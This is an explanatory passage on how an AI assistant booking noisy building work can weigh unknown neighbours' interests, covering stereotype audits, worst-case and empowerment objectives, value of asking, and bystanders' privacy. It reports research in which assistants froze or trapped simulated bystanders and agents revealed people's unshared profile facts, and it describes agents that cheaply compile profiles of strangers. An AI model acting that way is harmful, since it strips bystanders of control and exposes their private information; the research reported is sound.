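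To audit the estimates, the developer has to survey people who don't use the assistant. It has to recruit them by address rather than through the app, offer several languages, call at different hours, and pay respondents so that people who don't care about noise answer too. The survey should ask respondents to imagine that a neighbour's builders start at seven on a Saturday, then ask how much money would make up for it, whether they would complain, and to whom. The answers about complaining show how much the assistant can infer from a lack of complaints. The developer should record the assistant's own estimates before seeing any answers.

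The sample can be fairly small. If 7 per cent of one group and 16 per cent of another are badly affected, samples of 200 from each would typically show a gap of nearly three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. With 50 from each, the gap would typically be about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be chance. At 10 euros a person, the larger audit costs 4,000 euros.

The developer should compare predictions with answers within each group, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. An audit of 400 people might look like this:

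| | Less sensitive group | More sensitive group | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People asked | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Badly affected, by their own answers | 14 | 32 | 46 |
| Badly affected, as the assistant predicted | 4 | 42 | 46 |
| Badly affected people it missed | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| People it wrongly expected to be badly affected | 2 | 22 | 24 |

The assistant got the overall total exactly right but exaggerated the difference between the groups. It missed 12 of the 14 badly affected people in the less sensitive group and 12 of the 32 in the other. Light sleepers in a group with a reputation for tolerance are most at risk from the stereotype.

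A cheaper test, which needs no respondents, is to change only the name in a description and check whether the model's estimate changes. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) did this with 200 names and 211 short biographical texts, using about four million model answers. If the estimate changes, the developer knows that the model reacts to names, but not which estimate is closer to the truth. To find out, the developer can go back to the paid respondents and compare people from both groups who share the same direct cue, such as a note asking couriers not to ring before noon. If those people are equally sensitive in both groups, the assistant should ignore the group whenever it sees the note.

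## Acting when the estimate stays uncertain

Even a well-audited estimate leaves the assistant unsure about these particular twelve neighbours, and the builders want an answer. The assistant can go by the average, guard against the worst case, protect the neighbours' ability to choose for themselves, or find out more before it commits. These approaches can lead to different bookings from the same estimate.

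### Averaging over what strangers might want

The drilling example has averaged over possible neighbours from the start. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, build the same idea into reinforcement learning, in which an artificial agent tries out actions and learns to repeat those that earn reward. Their agent completes its own task first, and others then use the place in whatever state it left. On reaching its final state, *s*′, the agent receives

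α₁ × *r*₁ + γ × α₂ × Σ P(*V*) × *V*(*s*′)

Here *r*₁ is the reward for its own task. Each value function *V* measures how well someone with particular aims and abilities could do from a given state, and P(*V*) is the probability of that value function. The factor γ slightly discounts later outcomes. Alamdari and colleagues call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". Apart from the discount, this is the formula from the drilling example, with the weight *w* equal to α₂/α₁.

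Giving even a small weight to another agent's reward can prevent a large loss to that agent. In one experiment, two agents work at the same time in a simulated workshop with a single key, and the first also receives the second's reward multiplied by a weight. With a weight of zero, the first agent leaves with the key and scores −24, while the second can't finish its task and scores −123. With any weight above 1/90, the first agent returns the key, which lowers its own score by 1 point and raises the second agent's by 90. With a weight above 1, it also waits for the second agent to use the key first. This swaps their scores from −25 and −33 to −33 and −25, so the total is no better.

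A large weight on one person can also hurt somebody else. In another example, Alice gets very upset when anyone walks through her garden, which lies on the shortest path to an exit. An agent that gives her a weight of 1 walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, and a third agent then has to take the long way too.

Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they don't address how to obtain a realistic P(*V*). They suggest observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, all of which have the problems already described. Averaging therefore works well only if the estimate is already decent.

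### Planning for the worst case

*Be Considerate* also has a cautious variant, which replaces the average with the lowest *V*(*s*′) among all value functions with nonzero probability. A third variant penalises only losses by replacing each *V*(*s*′) with the smaller of *V*(*s*′) and *V*(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is the state before the agent did anything. The agent therefore gets no credit for leaving people better off.

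For example, several agents start from different places and each wants to play with a doll. The acting agent has to decide where to leave the doll. If it uses the average, it puts the doll close to most of the others. If it uses the worst case, it minimises the distance for whoever is furthest away. If it penalises only losses, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving the doll would make things worse for one of them.

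In the drilling example, the worst case for a 7 a.m. start is the 360-euro loss. The rule gives this case full weight even though its probability is one in a trillion, because it treats all nonzero probabilities alike. The early start would be justified only if the user saved more than 360 euros or the neighbours' weight were below 1/6.

The later start also has a bad worst case. All twelve neighbours might keep Saturday as a day of rest and value their quiet at 300 euros each, or 3,600 euros in total. Work on Monday could disrupt somebody recording an audiobook, and work on Tuesday could disrupt somebody taking an exam at home. Even cancelling the work could end badly, because the wall might hide a pipe that will flood the flat below. The rule therefore forbids almost everything unless the assistant picks the option with the mildest worst case, and that choice depends mostly on which disasters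 the designer thought to list.

Even if the assistant ignored every number of badly affected neighbours with a probability below 1 per cent, it would still refuse to book seven o'clock. The worst remaining case would be four badly affected neighbours, at a cost of 136 euros.

Caution about the worst possible case is different from concern for the worst-off person. Alamdari and colleagues also consider a reward based on the person with the lowest expected value, which they connect with Rawls. The twelve neighbours are all strangers with the same expected loss, so an assistant following this rule counts 4.80 euros once and books seven o'clock by a margin of more than 55 euros. The rule is far more permissive than the average because it leaves out the other eleven neighbours' losses.

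Penalising only losses can change the decision when somebody gains. Suppose one neighbour is the nurse who gets home at nine, and she would gain the equivalent of 30 euros if the drilling were over by then. Each of the other eleven has a 20 per cent chance of being badly affected, so their combined expected loss is 83.60 euros. Counting her gain reduces the total loss to 53.60 euros, which makes the early start worthwhile. If the assistant counts only losses relative to the later start, the total stays at 83.60 euros and the builders come later. That seems right to anyone who thinks the nurse's convenience can't make up for other people's lost sleep, but under this rule helping a bystander never counts in favour of an action.

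Worst-case planning is sometimes reasonable. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the old wall contains asbestos and that drilling would then do 200,000 euros' worth of harm. The expected harm is 200 euros, so an assistant that goes by the average would pay 50 euros to have the wall tested. If the chance were 1 in a million, the expected harm would be 20 cents, and it wouldn't pay for the test. When nobody can say which probability is closer, it is reasonable to plan for the worst case, because the harm would be grave and the test is cheap. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an ordinary noisy Saturday, because the noise does no grave harm and preventing it is more than a small burden.

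### Keeping people's options open

An assistant may not need to guess what strangers want if it can preserve their ability to get it. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot cook in a student kitchen. One of the paper's rewards depends on how many tasks other people can still start when the robot has finished, weighted by how likely they are to attempt each one. A robot that washes the pan and leaves some milk does well on this measure, whatever the next student wants for breakfast.

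The idea grew out of research on side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase as it crosses a room. An early method rewarded an agent for being able to return to its starting state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, point out that this fails once a task requires something irreversible. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, and once it has broken one, it loses no further reward by setting the kitchen on fire. The method also can't help the builders choose between starting at seven and starting at eleven, because the hole they make is equally irreversible at either time.

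Krakovna and colleagues instead reward the agent for how easily it could complete other tasks afterwards, treating every possible goal state as equally likely. Breaking a vase rules out every future task that needs it. But the reward also gives the agent a reason to take food from someone who is eating, since tasks that involve the food become impossible once it is eaten. To prevent this, they compare the outcome with a baseline, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and stop rewarding the agent for preserving options that would have disappeared anyway. Their measure still concerns what the agent could do next, which can differ a lot from what a neighbour could do.

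Empowerment measures a person's own influence. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, and Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, give the definition as

empowerment = maximum over ways of choosing A of [H(S) − H(S | A)]

A is the person's sequence of actions and S is the state that results. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The expression in brackets, called mutual information, is how much knowing her actions reduces uncertainty about the result. Her empowerment is 2 bits if she can reliably bring about any of four different results, and zero if she can bring about only one. It is also zero if a lottery picks among the four, because her actions then make no difference.

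Suppose a neighbour hears on Thursday about Saturday morning's drilling. He can sleep through it with earplugs, go to bed early, stay with his sister, or ask for a different time. That gives him four results to choose from, or 2 bits. If nobody tells him, he has no reason to do any of these on the right day, so he is left with one result. (Strictly, empowerment also counts what he could do by chance, so an assistant would have to model what he knows.) The assistant can tell that a warning would help him without knowing which option he would prefer.

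Du and colleagues tested empowerment as a way to help users. In a simulated grid, blocks that only an assistant could move surrounded a person on four sides. An assistant that inferred her goal from two candidates, one of them correct, always succeeded, taking 2.57 steps on average. It succeeded in only 50 per cent of trials when it considered every space as a possible goal, and in 55 per cent when neither candidate was correct. Sometimes it pushed a block on top of her goal, and she then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clue. An assistant that maximised her empowerment succeeded every time but took 4.8 steps. Helping her without guessing her goal was therefore slower but avoided some bad failures.

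Researchers have since applied the method to harder problems. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) presents a version that scales better, and *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses the method to train a language model coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the design decisions to the programmer. In both papers, the assistant empowers the person it works for.

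Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, extend the approach to whole populations. They object that classical empowerment says little about whether people can achieve goals, and that it ignores human error. They measure a person's power as

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*²

where the sum covers all the goals she might have, and *C* is the probability that she would achieve a goal if she had it, discounted for delay. Squaring *C* favours reliability, so four goals with an even chance each count for only as much as one certain goal. They then combine people's power in a way that gives more weight to those who have less:

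*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*)

with a higher ξ for a stronger aversion to inequality. Take ξ as 1. Two neighbours who can each choose among four certain outcomes have 2 bits each, and *P* is 1. If one has two outcomes and the other sixteen, they have 5 bits between them instead of 4, but *P* falls to about 0.83. An assistant with this objective would not compensate for trapping one neighbour by giving another more freedom than he needs.

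The only information Heitzig and Potham's assistant would need about people's goals is statistical, so the approach suits strangers well. The assistant would also need models of how people behave when they have a given goal and how the world responds. Their paper is theoretical and leaves the tests to a companion paper.

All these measures track what people can do, so they miss how people feel. In the drilling example, a man whom the drill wakes at seven can do more in the next hour than if he were still asleep, so a measure with a short horizon would count the drill as a benefit to him. A longer horizon might capture how little he gets done that afternoon, but not how miserable he feels. Options are a good proxy when the danger is that an assistant will block, reserve or use up something other people need, but a poor one when the harm is pain, noise or grief.

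### When the user's gain costs the bystander control

Meeting rooms and shared infrastructure are the sort of case where options matter. Yang and colleagues measured how often an assistant that helps one person takes control away from another. They define bystander disempowerment as

*D* = bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

where each term adds up empowerment over a whole episode, with later steps discounted. If *D* is above zero, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. The reference assistant in the experiments acts at random. Yang and colleagues use the influence that people's actions have under their actual behaviour instead of the maximum in the classical definition, and estimate it over the next three steps.

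They also prove a condition under which disempowerment must occur. Some actions help the user at the bystander's expense. If the trained assistant takes these actions more often than the reference assistant does, and the resulting losses exceed the bystander's gains from the assistant's other actions, the bystander ends up with less control. This is close to just adding up gains and losses, but it attributes the disempowerment to the assistant's behavior rather than to the layout of the room.

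The experiments used 400 layouts on a grid of 5 by 5 squares, with walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each head for a goal, and a new one appears when they reach it. Boxes block both of them, and the assistant can move boxes. The assistant learned either by maximising the user's empowerment or by inferring the user's goal and helping her reach it. Neither objective included the bystander. Each row of the table covers 100 layouts and gives the share in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

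| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43 per cent | 49 per cent |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56 per cent | 61 per cent |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31 per cent | 58 per cent |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27 per cent | 96 per cent |

The difference between the objectives could be due to chance in the first two rows but not in the last two. The power to freeze the bystander for three steps had very different effects under the two objectives. The assistant that inferred the user's goal repeatedly froze the bystander when he tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated his movements as noise that interfered with her goal. The assistant that maximised her empowerment already assumed that the bystander moved at random, so it had less reason to stop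 him.

A more powerful assistant didn't always do more harm. An assistant that could move any box had more ways to help the user, and when it maximised her empowerment, it disempowered the bystander less often than one that had to stand next to a box to move it. This is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that a capable assistant with a suitable objective can help its user while being considerate of others.

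The assistants got in the bystander's way by different means. One that could only push boxes stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes into a narrow passage and stood in it. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left him there because the user never needed that corner.

Whether this last case counts as disempowerment depends on the baseline. Leaving the box in place is disempowering compared with a random assistant, which sometimes moves the box and frees the bystander, but not compared with an assistant that does nothing. People disagree about whether a manager's scheduling assistant wrongs a colleague by failing to free up a room for him, and choosing a baseline assumes an answer without defending it.

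Yang and colleagues also tried a remedy, an assistant that maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 further layouts in which reaching the goal required a key. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. With the joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of the 106 and did not change significantly in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer. Yang and colleagues weighted the two equally for simplicity, and they see no obvious way to find the right weights.

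The percentages come from small grids and don't estimate how often real assistants disempower people. The generator deliberately starts the user where boxes can trap her, so that she needs help. The bystander follows a fixed plan and never adapts or objects. The joint objective also requires the assistant to know what the bystander can do, which is easy on a grid of 25 squares but hard for twelve households. Two findings still apply to real assistants. An assistant can disempower a bystander with no incentive to do so, and changing its objective changes how much it disempowers them.

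### What it is worth to ask first

Averages, worst cases and options all take the assistant's ignorance as given. It could also reduce that ignorance. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before taking it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, follow a 1961 textbook by Raiffa and Schlaifer and write it for a question *q* as

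value of *q* = Σ P(answer) × (value of the best action given that answer) − value of the best action now

The assistant should ask if this exceeds the cost of asking.

With a 10 per cent share of badly affected neighbours, an assistant that can't learn any more books the seven o'clock start, for an expected gain of 2.40 euros over a later one. Suppose instead that it could find out exactly how many are badly affected.

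| Badly affected neighbours | Probability | Result of a 7 a.m. start | Best choice | Result of the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.2 per cent | +36 euros | 7 a.m. | +36 euros |
| 1 | 37.7 per cent | +8 euros | 7 a.m. | +8 euros |
| 2 or more | 34.1 per cent | −20 euros or worse | Later | 0 euros |

The expected result is 0.282 × 36 + 0.377 × 8, or about 13.18 euros. Knowing the number is therefore worth 13.18 − 2.40, or about 10.80 euros. All of that value comes from the 34 per cent of cases in which the assistant would otherwise have woken at least two people who needed sleep.

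The same calculation for other shares shows when a question is pointless.

| Share badly affected | Best expected result without asking | With the number known | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 32.64 euros | 32.77 euros | 0.13 euros |
| 5 per cent | 19.20 euros | 22.18 euros | 2.98 euros |
| 10 per cent | 2.40 euros | 13.18 euros | 10.78 euros |
| 20 per cent | 0 euros | 4.12 euros | 4.12 euros |
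| 50 per cent | 0 euros | 0.03 euros | 0.03 euros |

Information is most useful when the estimated share is near the break-even point, because that is where it is most likely to change the booking. When the estimated share is 50 per cent, the assistant is about as uncertain as it can be about any one neighbour, but it should choose the later start whatever it learns.

Uncertainty alone is therefore a bad reason to ask. Suppose the assistant knows that exactly one neighbour is badly affected but not which one. Finding out would remove about 3.6 bits of uncertainty, but the booking would stay at seven. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) criticises methods that choose questions by how much uncertainty they remove, since those methods can favour questions that are irrelevant to the task.

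Two groups have tested assistants that estimate the value of a question before asking it. In tests with simulated users, Dong and colleagues' method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and shopping. On household tasks such as making an omelette to someone's taste, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences, against 44 per cent for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions when they had more time to think, so a developer can't count on a cleverer assistant to ask more readily.

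Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that asking first often adds little if the user can easily correct the assistant afterwards. Their assistant detected this and asked less. Asking less is sensible when a user can reject a draft, but not when the action affects neighbours who learn of the booking only once the drilling starts. An assistant that has learned from its users to act first and fix mistakes later will ask strangers too rarely.

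### A notice in the stairwell

The assistant can't learn the exact number, but it can ask the user to put up a notice a few days ahead with the planned time and a phone number. Suppose half the badly affected neighbours would object and nobody else would. There is then a 54 per cent chance that nobody objects. Silence would lower each neighbour's chance of being badly affected from 10 to about 5.3 per cent, and the early start would then be worth 18.30 euros. If even one neighbour objects, the expected loss exceeds the saving, so the assistant books a later time. Putting up the notice therefore has an expected value of 0.54 × 18.30, or about 9.90 euros, which is 7.50 euros more than booking based on the guess alone.

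How much the notice helps depends on who replies. If only 5 per cent of badly affected neighbours would object, perhaps because the notice is in a language they don't read, it is worth about 1.30 euros. If half of them would object, but so would 5 per cent of the other neighbours, it is worth about 4.50 euros. In that case, one objection would no longer be enough reason to move the builders, since it might well come from someone who is hardly bothered. An assistant that treated every objection as a veto would let the people readiest to object decide for the whole building.

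Questions also take effort, including from bystanders. Dong and colleagues subtract the effort a question requires of the user, but here twelve other people also have to read the notice. If we value each person's reading at 10 cents and the user's time at 1.80 euros, the total is 3 euros, and the notice is still worthwhile in every version except the one that almost nobody answers. It wouldn't be worthwhile for a delivery that might ring the wrong bell.

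Besides collecting information, a notice gives neighbours a chance to avoid the noise, which even an accurate guess about their preferences cannot do. Suppose every badly affected neighbour can spend the night elsewhere for 20 euros, as the man with the sister could. Each one's loss falls from 30 to 20 euros, and the building's expected loss falls from 57.60 to 45.60. The notice therefore improves the early start by 12 euros even if nobody replies, which is more than perfect knowledge was worth. In most buildings, some of these neighbours will have nowhere else to go, but if only half can get away, the notice is still worth 6 euros. It also means the assistant doesn't have to search for the neighbours online, which would intrude on their privacy.

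### Waiting, and steps that can be undone

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a well-known result to prove that free information never makes the expected outcome worse, so long as the question changes nothing except what the assistant knows. Waiting for replies can break that condition if the builders give the slot to another customer. If losing the slot means a later start, the assistant should still wait for the replies to the first version of the notice unless the chance of losing the slot is above about 76 per cent. At that point, the 9.90 euros from waiting falls to 2.40, the same as from booking at once.

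*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) notes that an agent can continue with other work while it waits for an answer, so the assistant can compare plasterers on Wednesday and read the replies on Friday. But the question has to come early. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats the timing of a question as part of its value, and a notice posted after the user has paid a non-refundable deposit does little good.

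A booking that the user can cancel combines the two. The assistant books the builders for seven o'clock, puts up the notice, and moves them to a later time if someone objects. This works only if moving them is cheap. After one objection, the early start has an expected result of −8.20 euros. If the builders charge 10 euros to change the time, the assistant would do better to keep the booking and wake people up, which means it would have asked for objections and then ignored them.

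"Reversible" also has to mean reversible for the bystander. The user can cancel a booking, but that doesn't restore the Saturday morning the night worker has already lost. Even an action that could be undone stays in place if nobody reports the harm. A coding assistant has an advantage over one that books builders because it can apply a change to shared infrastructure for a few developers first, run their tests, and restore the old version if something breaks, without waiting for a complaint.

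Finally, there may be other options than starting at seven or eleven. Suppose the builders could arrive at seven, spend the first hours measuring and covering the furniture, and start drilling when they would have with an eleven o'clock start. If this saves the user 40 of her 60 euros and the neighbours hear nothing early, it beats the 13.18 euros the assistant could expect with perfect knowledge of the building. It works equally well whether the building has no night workers or four, so the assistant doesn't need to know how many there are. An assistant that is stuck on an estimate should look for options like this before refining the estimate further.

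## What it costs bystanders to be modelled

An assistant can often be more considerate toward people if it knows more about them. If it knew the sleeping hours, health and religion of all twelve neighbours, it could pick a time for the drilling that suited nearly everybody. But it would then hold a file on twelve people who never agreed to this and may not know the assistant exists. The night worker on the third floor might be glad to sleep until noon and still resent how the assistant found out he needed to.

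The man on the third floor could object to several things the assistant does. The assistant collects data when it finds his posts about night shifts. It infers a new fact when it works out from the times of those posts that he sleeps until about one in the afternoon. (Inferred data are facts about a person that somebody predicted from other data, rather than facts the person supplied.) It keeps a profile if it stores the result for later decisions, and it discloses the profile if it tells the user that he works nights.

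These steps don't always happen together. An assistant that reads only the user's messages may collect nothing new and still infer that a neighbour is ill, because the user once offered to do his shopping. It may also record his voice through a microphone and delete the recording without inferring anything. *Position* (2025) argues that privacy in language models involves more than memorisation, in which a model repeats personal details from its training text. Removing the night worker's posts from the training text would stop the model from repeating them, but the assistant could still find the posts online and draw conclusions from them.

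Most bystanders enter an assistant's records through the user. In their review of assistants that involve other people, Chen and colleagues describe how an assistant can collect information about people who never deal with it directly, either from the user's mail, calendar, documents and photos or from a microphone or camera that also captures whoever is nearby. Only 23 of the 123 roles they coded belonged to such people, so research on them is still rather limited.

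### What other people give away

A company can also build a file on someone, called a shadow profile, from data that other people, such as his friends, have supplied. Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice* traces public awareness of the practice to a bug at Facebook in 2013, which exposed the e-mail addresses and phone numbers of about 6 million users to their friends. Some users then noticed that their profiles included phone numbers they had never given to Facebook. Facebook had taken the numbers from their friends' contact lists.

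Those people had accounts, but social networks can also make predictions about people who don't. Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, showed that a network could often predict whether two non-members knew each other, using only members' ties and their e-mail contacts. Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, used archived pages from Friendster, a social network that had closed, to test what it could have predicted at different stages of its growth about people who had not yet joined. Their friends' data predicted their sexual orientation and relationship status, because people's friendships follow patterns in both. The predictions improved as the network grew and as more members shared their contact lists, and each of these increased the effect of the other.

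In *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network* (2018), Garcia, Goel and colleagues repeated the test on a network that was still running. For each person in a random sample, they looked only at friends who had joined Twitter before that person and used its phone app, which they took as a sign that those friends had shared their contacts. They guessed that the person lived in the most common city among those friends. They got the city right 32 per cent of the time, and their median error was 69 kilometres, compared with about 6,300 kilometres when they guessed from the same number of random users.

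An assistant that knows the neighbours' address doesn't need to infer their city, but the same method should work for other things that friends tend to share. These may include night work, since nurses know a lot of nurses. Both studies tested people who eventually joined, because only their answers could be checked, and people who never join may be harder to predict. According to Science News, Garcia also stressed that he had shown such profiles to be possible, not that companies were building them for non-users.

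In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017) studied 927 Twitter users and the 15 people each user mentioned most often. They estimated how often an ideal method could guess the next word a user would write.

| Posts available to the method | Upper limit on correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Random users' posts | 51.2 per cent |
| The person's own earlier posts | about 53 per cent |
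| Contacts' posts | 60.8 per cent |
| Contacts' posts and the person's own | 64.0 per cent |

All the figures except the second are extrapolations to an unlimited number of other people. The person's contacts alone therefore give 95 per cent of the achievable accuracy, and eight or nine contacts are about as informative as the person's own past.

The 95 per cent figure is a limit on how well someone's words can be guessed from his friends' posts, not a measure of how much his friends reveal about him. Random users' posts already reach 80 per cent of the same ceiling, because English is repetitive and everyone discusses the same news. Real friends add less than 10 points to that. The study did not try to predict behaviour such as when people sleep.

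### What a stranger's own words give away

Language models can infer much more from text that the stranger wrote himself. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine models the public comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight traits, including income, location and relationship status. The models got up to 85 per cent right with their first guess and 95 per cent within three guesses, at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers. One commenter had complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 correctly guessed Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. Using software to remove personal details from the text first didn't solve the problem, because the models also used slang and other small cues.

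The researchers had to label the traits themselves by reading the comments, so the 85 per cent figure measures agreement with careful readers, not with the commenters' own answers. They also assigned only 1,184 of a possible 4,160 labels. Presumably most comments said too little about most traits, even though the researchers had picked forums where people were likely to reveal them.

Newer systems also find the text they read. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that takes a person's details, typically a full name and an employer or university, and assembles a profile from public sources. They report that each profile took no more than ten minutes and cost less than 3 dollars, and that over 90 per cent of the agent's facts were correct.

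The agent can combine details that are harmless separately. In one example, a student posts a conference acceptance e-mail with her name covered. Another of her posts praises the food near campus, and the site shows which city she posted from. That city has only one university, so her name can be found in the conference's public list of papers. An assistant could identify a neighbour from an anonymous complaint about the staircase in the same way. But accuracy doesn't measure how complete a profile is, and a bus driver may leave far fewer traces than a researcher.

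### What an assistant remembers and repeats

Many assistants now keep notes between conversations, so a guess about a neighbour can outlast the task that prompted it. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96 per cent of them without the user asking, and 35 per cent of the users had health information in memory. The figures don't show how many entries concerned other people, but people who talk about their lives for long usually mention family and colleagues.

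These notes can then reach outsiders. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Gemini, Google's assistant, sent e-mails for users. Gemini revealed 71 per cent of the personal attributes in the test at least once, although nobody had mentioned them in the conversations that led to the e-mails. They included relatives' names, a mother's maiden name, and the fact that a user's family had cut him off after he came out as gay. That last detail is about his parents as well as him.

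Disclosure to the user can be just as harmful, since people may care more about what their neighbour knows than about what a distant company stores. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) tested for such disclosure in a virtual environment that several people shared with an AI agent, which had a profile of each of them. When one person asked about something another had never said aloud, the agent revealed it 47.5 per cent of the time. Instructing the agent to use only what people had said aloud reduced this to 24.4 per cent, and a stricter instruction that each profile was confidential to its owner reduced it to 8.8 per cent.

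The strict version also made the agent refuse many questions about facts that people had already shared, and the share it answered fell from 75 to 20.5 per cent. With the milder instruction, the rate fell only to 61.5 per cent, which could have been chance. The agent had no instructions about privacy at first, so the 47.5 per cent was its default behaviour rather than a failure to follow a rule.

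### Why the user's consent isn't enough

The user may have agreed to let her assistant read her messages because it saves her time, but her choice also affects other people. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) explains that this happens because one person's data help to predict another's. Economists call an effect on someone outside a transaction an externality.

Their simplest case has two people and a platform that wants to predict a trait of each. The traits follow a bell curve and have a correlation of ρ. If each trait has a variance of 1 and the platform learns the first person's trait exactly, it can remove

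ρ²

of its uncertainty about the second person's. With a correlation of 0.9, it learns 81 per cent of what there is to know about her without seeing any of her data.

Suppose the platform values full information about either person at 1. The first person values her privacy at 0.5, so she sells her data, which creates a gain of 0.5. Her data also reveals information about the second person, who values her own privacy at 3. That information is worth 0.81 to the platform, but its disclosure harms the second person by 2.43, a net loss of 1.62. The sale therefore leaves the three of them 1.12 worse off in total, although the buyer and seller are both satisfied.

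It also makes the second person look careless about her privacy. She can now protect only the remaining 19 per cent, so she would sell her data for 0.57 instead of 3. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that people's willingness to share data doesn't prove they place little value on privacy. A stranger is worse off than the second person because nobody offers to buy his data.

In their model, competition doesn't fix this and may make it worse. They propose that an intermediary transform people's data before sharing it, to remove correlations with other people's data. An assistant could use a cruder method, such as remembering that its user likes early starts but discarding the message in which her neighbour mentioned his chemotherapy.

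But surveys are useful because of the same correlation. The 10 per cent figure would be worthless if we could learn nothing about the neighbours from strangers' answers. By this measure, everyone who answers a survey about noise reveals a little about everyone who resembles them, and it would be odd to say that they have all invaded the neighbours' privacy.

### Where information belongs

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains what is wrong with modelling bystanders in terms of where information goes. People share information in a particular setting, and each setting has norms about how it may travel. A flow of information that breaks those norms violates privacy even if the information was never secret. Chen and colleagues, who base their profiling study on the theory, list five things that describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type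 of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes.

Suppose the night worker meets the user on the stairs and tells her he is working nights this month. He is the sender and the subject, she is the recipient, and he probably tells her so that she will be considerate. If she asks her assistant to book the builders around his sleep, she is using the information much as he intended. If the assistant includes it in an e-mail to the building firm, the recipient and the purpose have changed, and strangers now know when his flat is empty. Adding his public posts about night shifts to a file on the building's residents would also change the recipient and the purpose, because he wrote the posts for people who might sympathise.

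The theory distinguishes cases that the division between public and private treats as the same. It gives less guidance where no norms exist yet, and few people have settled expectations about what a neighbour's assistant may read. For such cases, Nissenbaum proposes asking whether a new flow of information serves the purposes and values of the setting at least as well as the old ones did. By that test, an assistant could probably use a remark to protect someone's sleep, but probably not to sell him earplugs. A developer still has to make many such judgements without hearing from the neighbour, which brings back some of the uncertainty the assistant was trying to resolve.

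### The smoker and the medical study

Differential privacy draws the line elsewhere. Cynthia Dwork and other computer scientists introduced it in 2006 as a mathematical definition of what an analysis may reveal about the people in its data. An analysis satisfies it if, for every possible result,

P(result with his data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without his data)

and the same holds with the two swapped. The number ε sets the strength of the guarantee. When it is close to zero, the results are almost equally probable whether or not he took part.

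In the standard example, a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and a smoker's insurer raises his premium. He is worse off, and the insurer knows more about his health. But the study would have found the same thing without him, so on this view the insurer learned about smokers in general, and the study did not violate his privacy.

A survey about noise can meet the definition with a pair of coins. Each person tosses one in private. On heads, she answers truthfully whether early drilling would affect her badly. On tails, she tosses the other coin and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. If the true share is 10 per cent, 30 per cent of people say "yes", because

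0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30

and the surveyor can work backward from 30 to 10. A "yes" from one person raises the probability that she is badly affected only from 10 to 25 per cent. Badly affected people say "yes" three times as often as others, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

This protection reduces accuracy. With 1,000 respondents, the typical error in the share is about 2.9 points, compared with 0.9 for a survey without coins, so the surveyor needs about nine times as many people for the same precision. The lost accuracy matters when a difference of 0.7 points can move the builders from seven o'clock to eleven.

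### Whether group estimates are harmless

An assistant that relies on population statistics may still harm people's privacy, even when they weren't in the data. The neighbours weren't in the survey, and the assistant would have had the same 10 per cent without them.

The smoker might not find this comforting. His insurer needed to know both that smoking causes cancer and that he smokes. Differential privacy protects the people in the study that established that smoking causes cancer, but it doesn't limit how the insurer learned that he smokes.

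Suppose a perfectly private survey finds that 85 per cent of people whose shutters stay closed until two on weekdays either work nights or are ill. An assistant that has seen a third-floor neighbour's shutters closed until two each weekday can now be fairly sure that he works nights or is ill, even though he never answered a question. Refusing to take part in the survey couldn't have prevented this inference, and removing him from every database wouldn't prevent it either. The objection that group predictions can expose individuals is therefore correct, and the danger increases as the prediction becomes more accurate and the group narrower.

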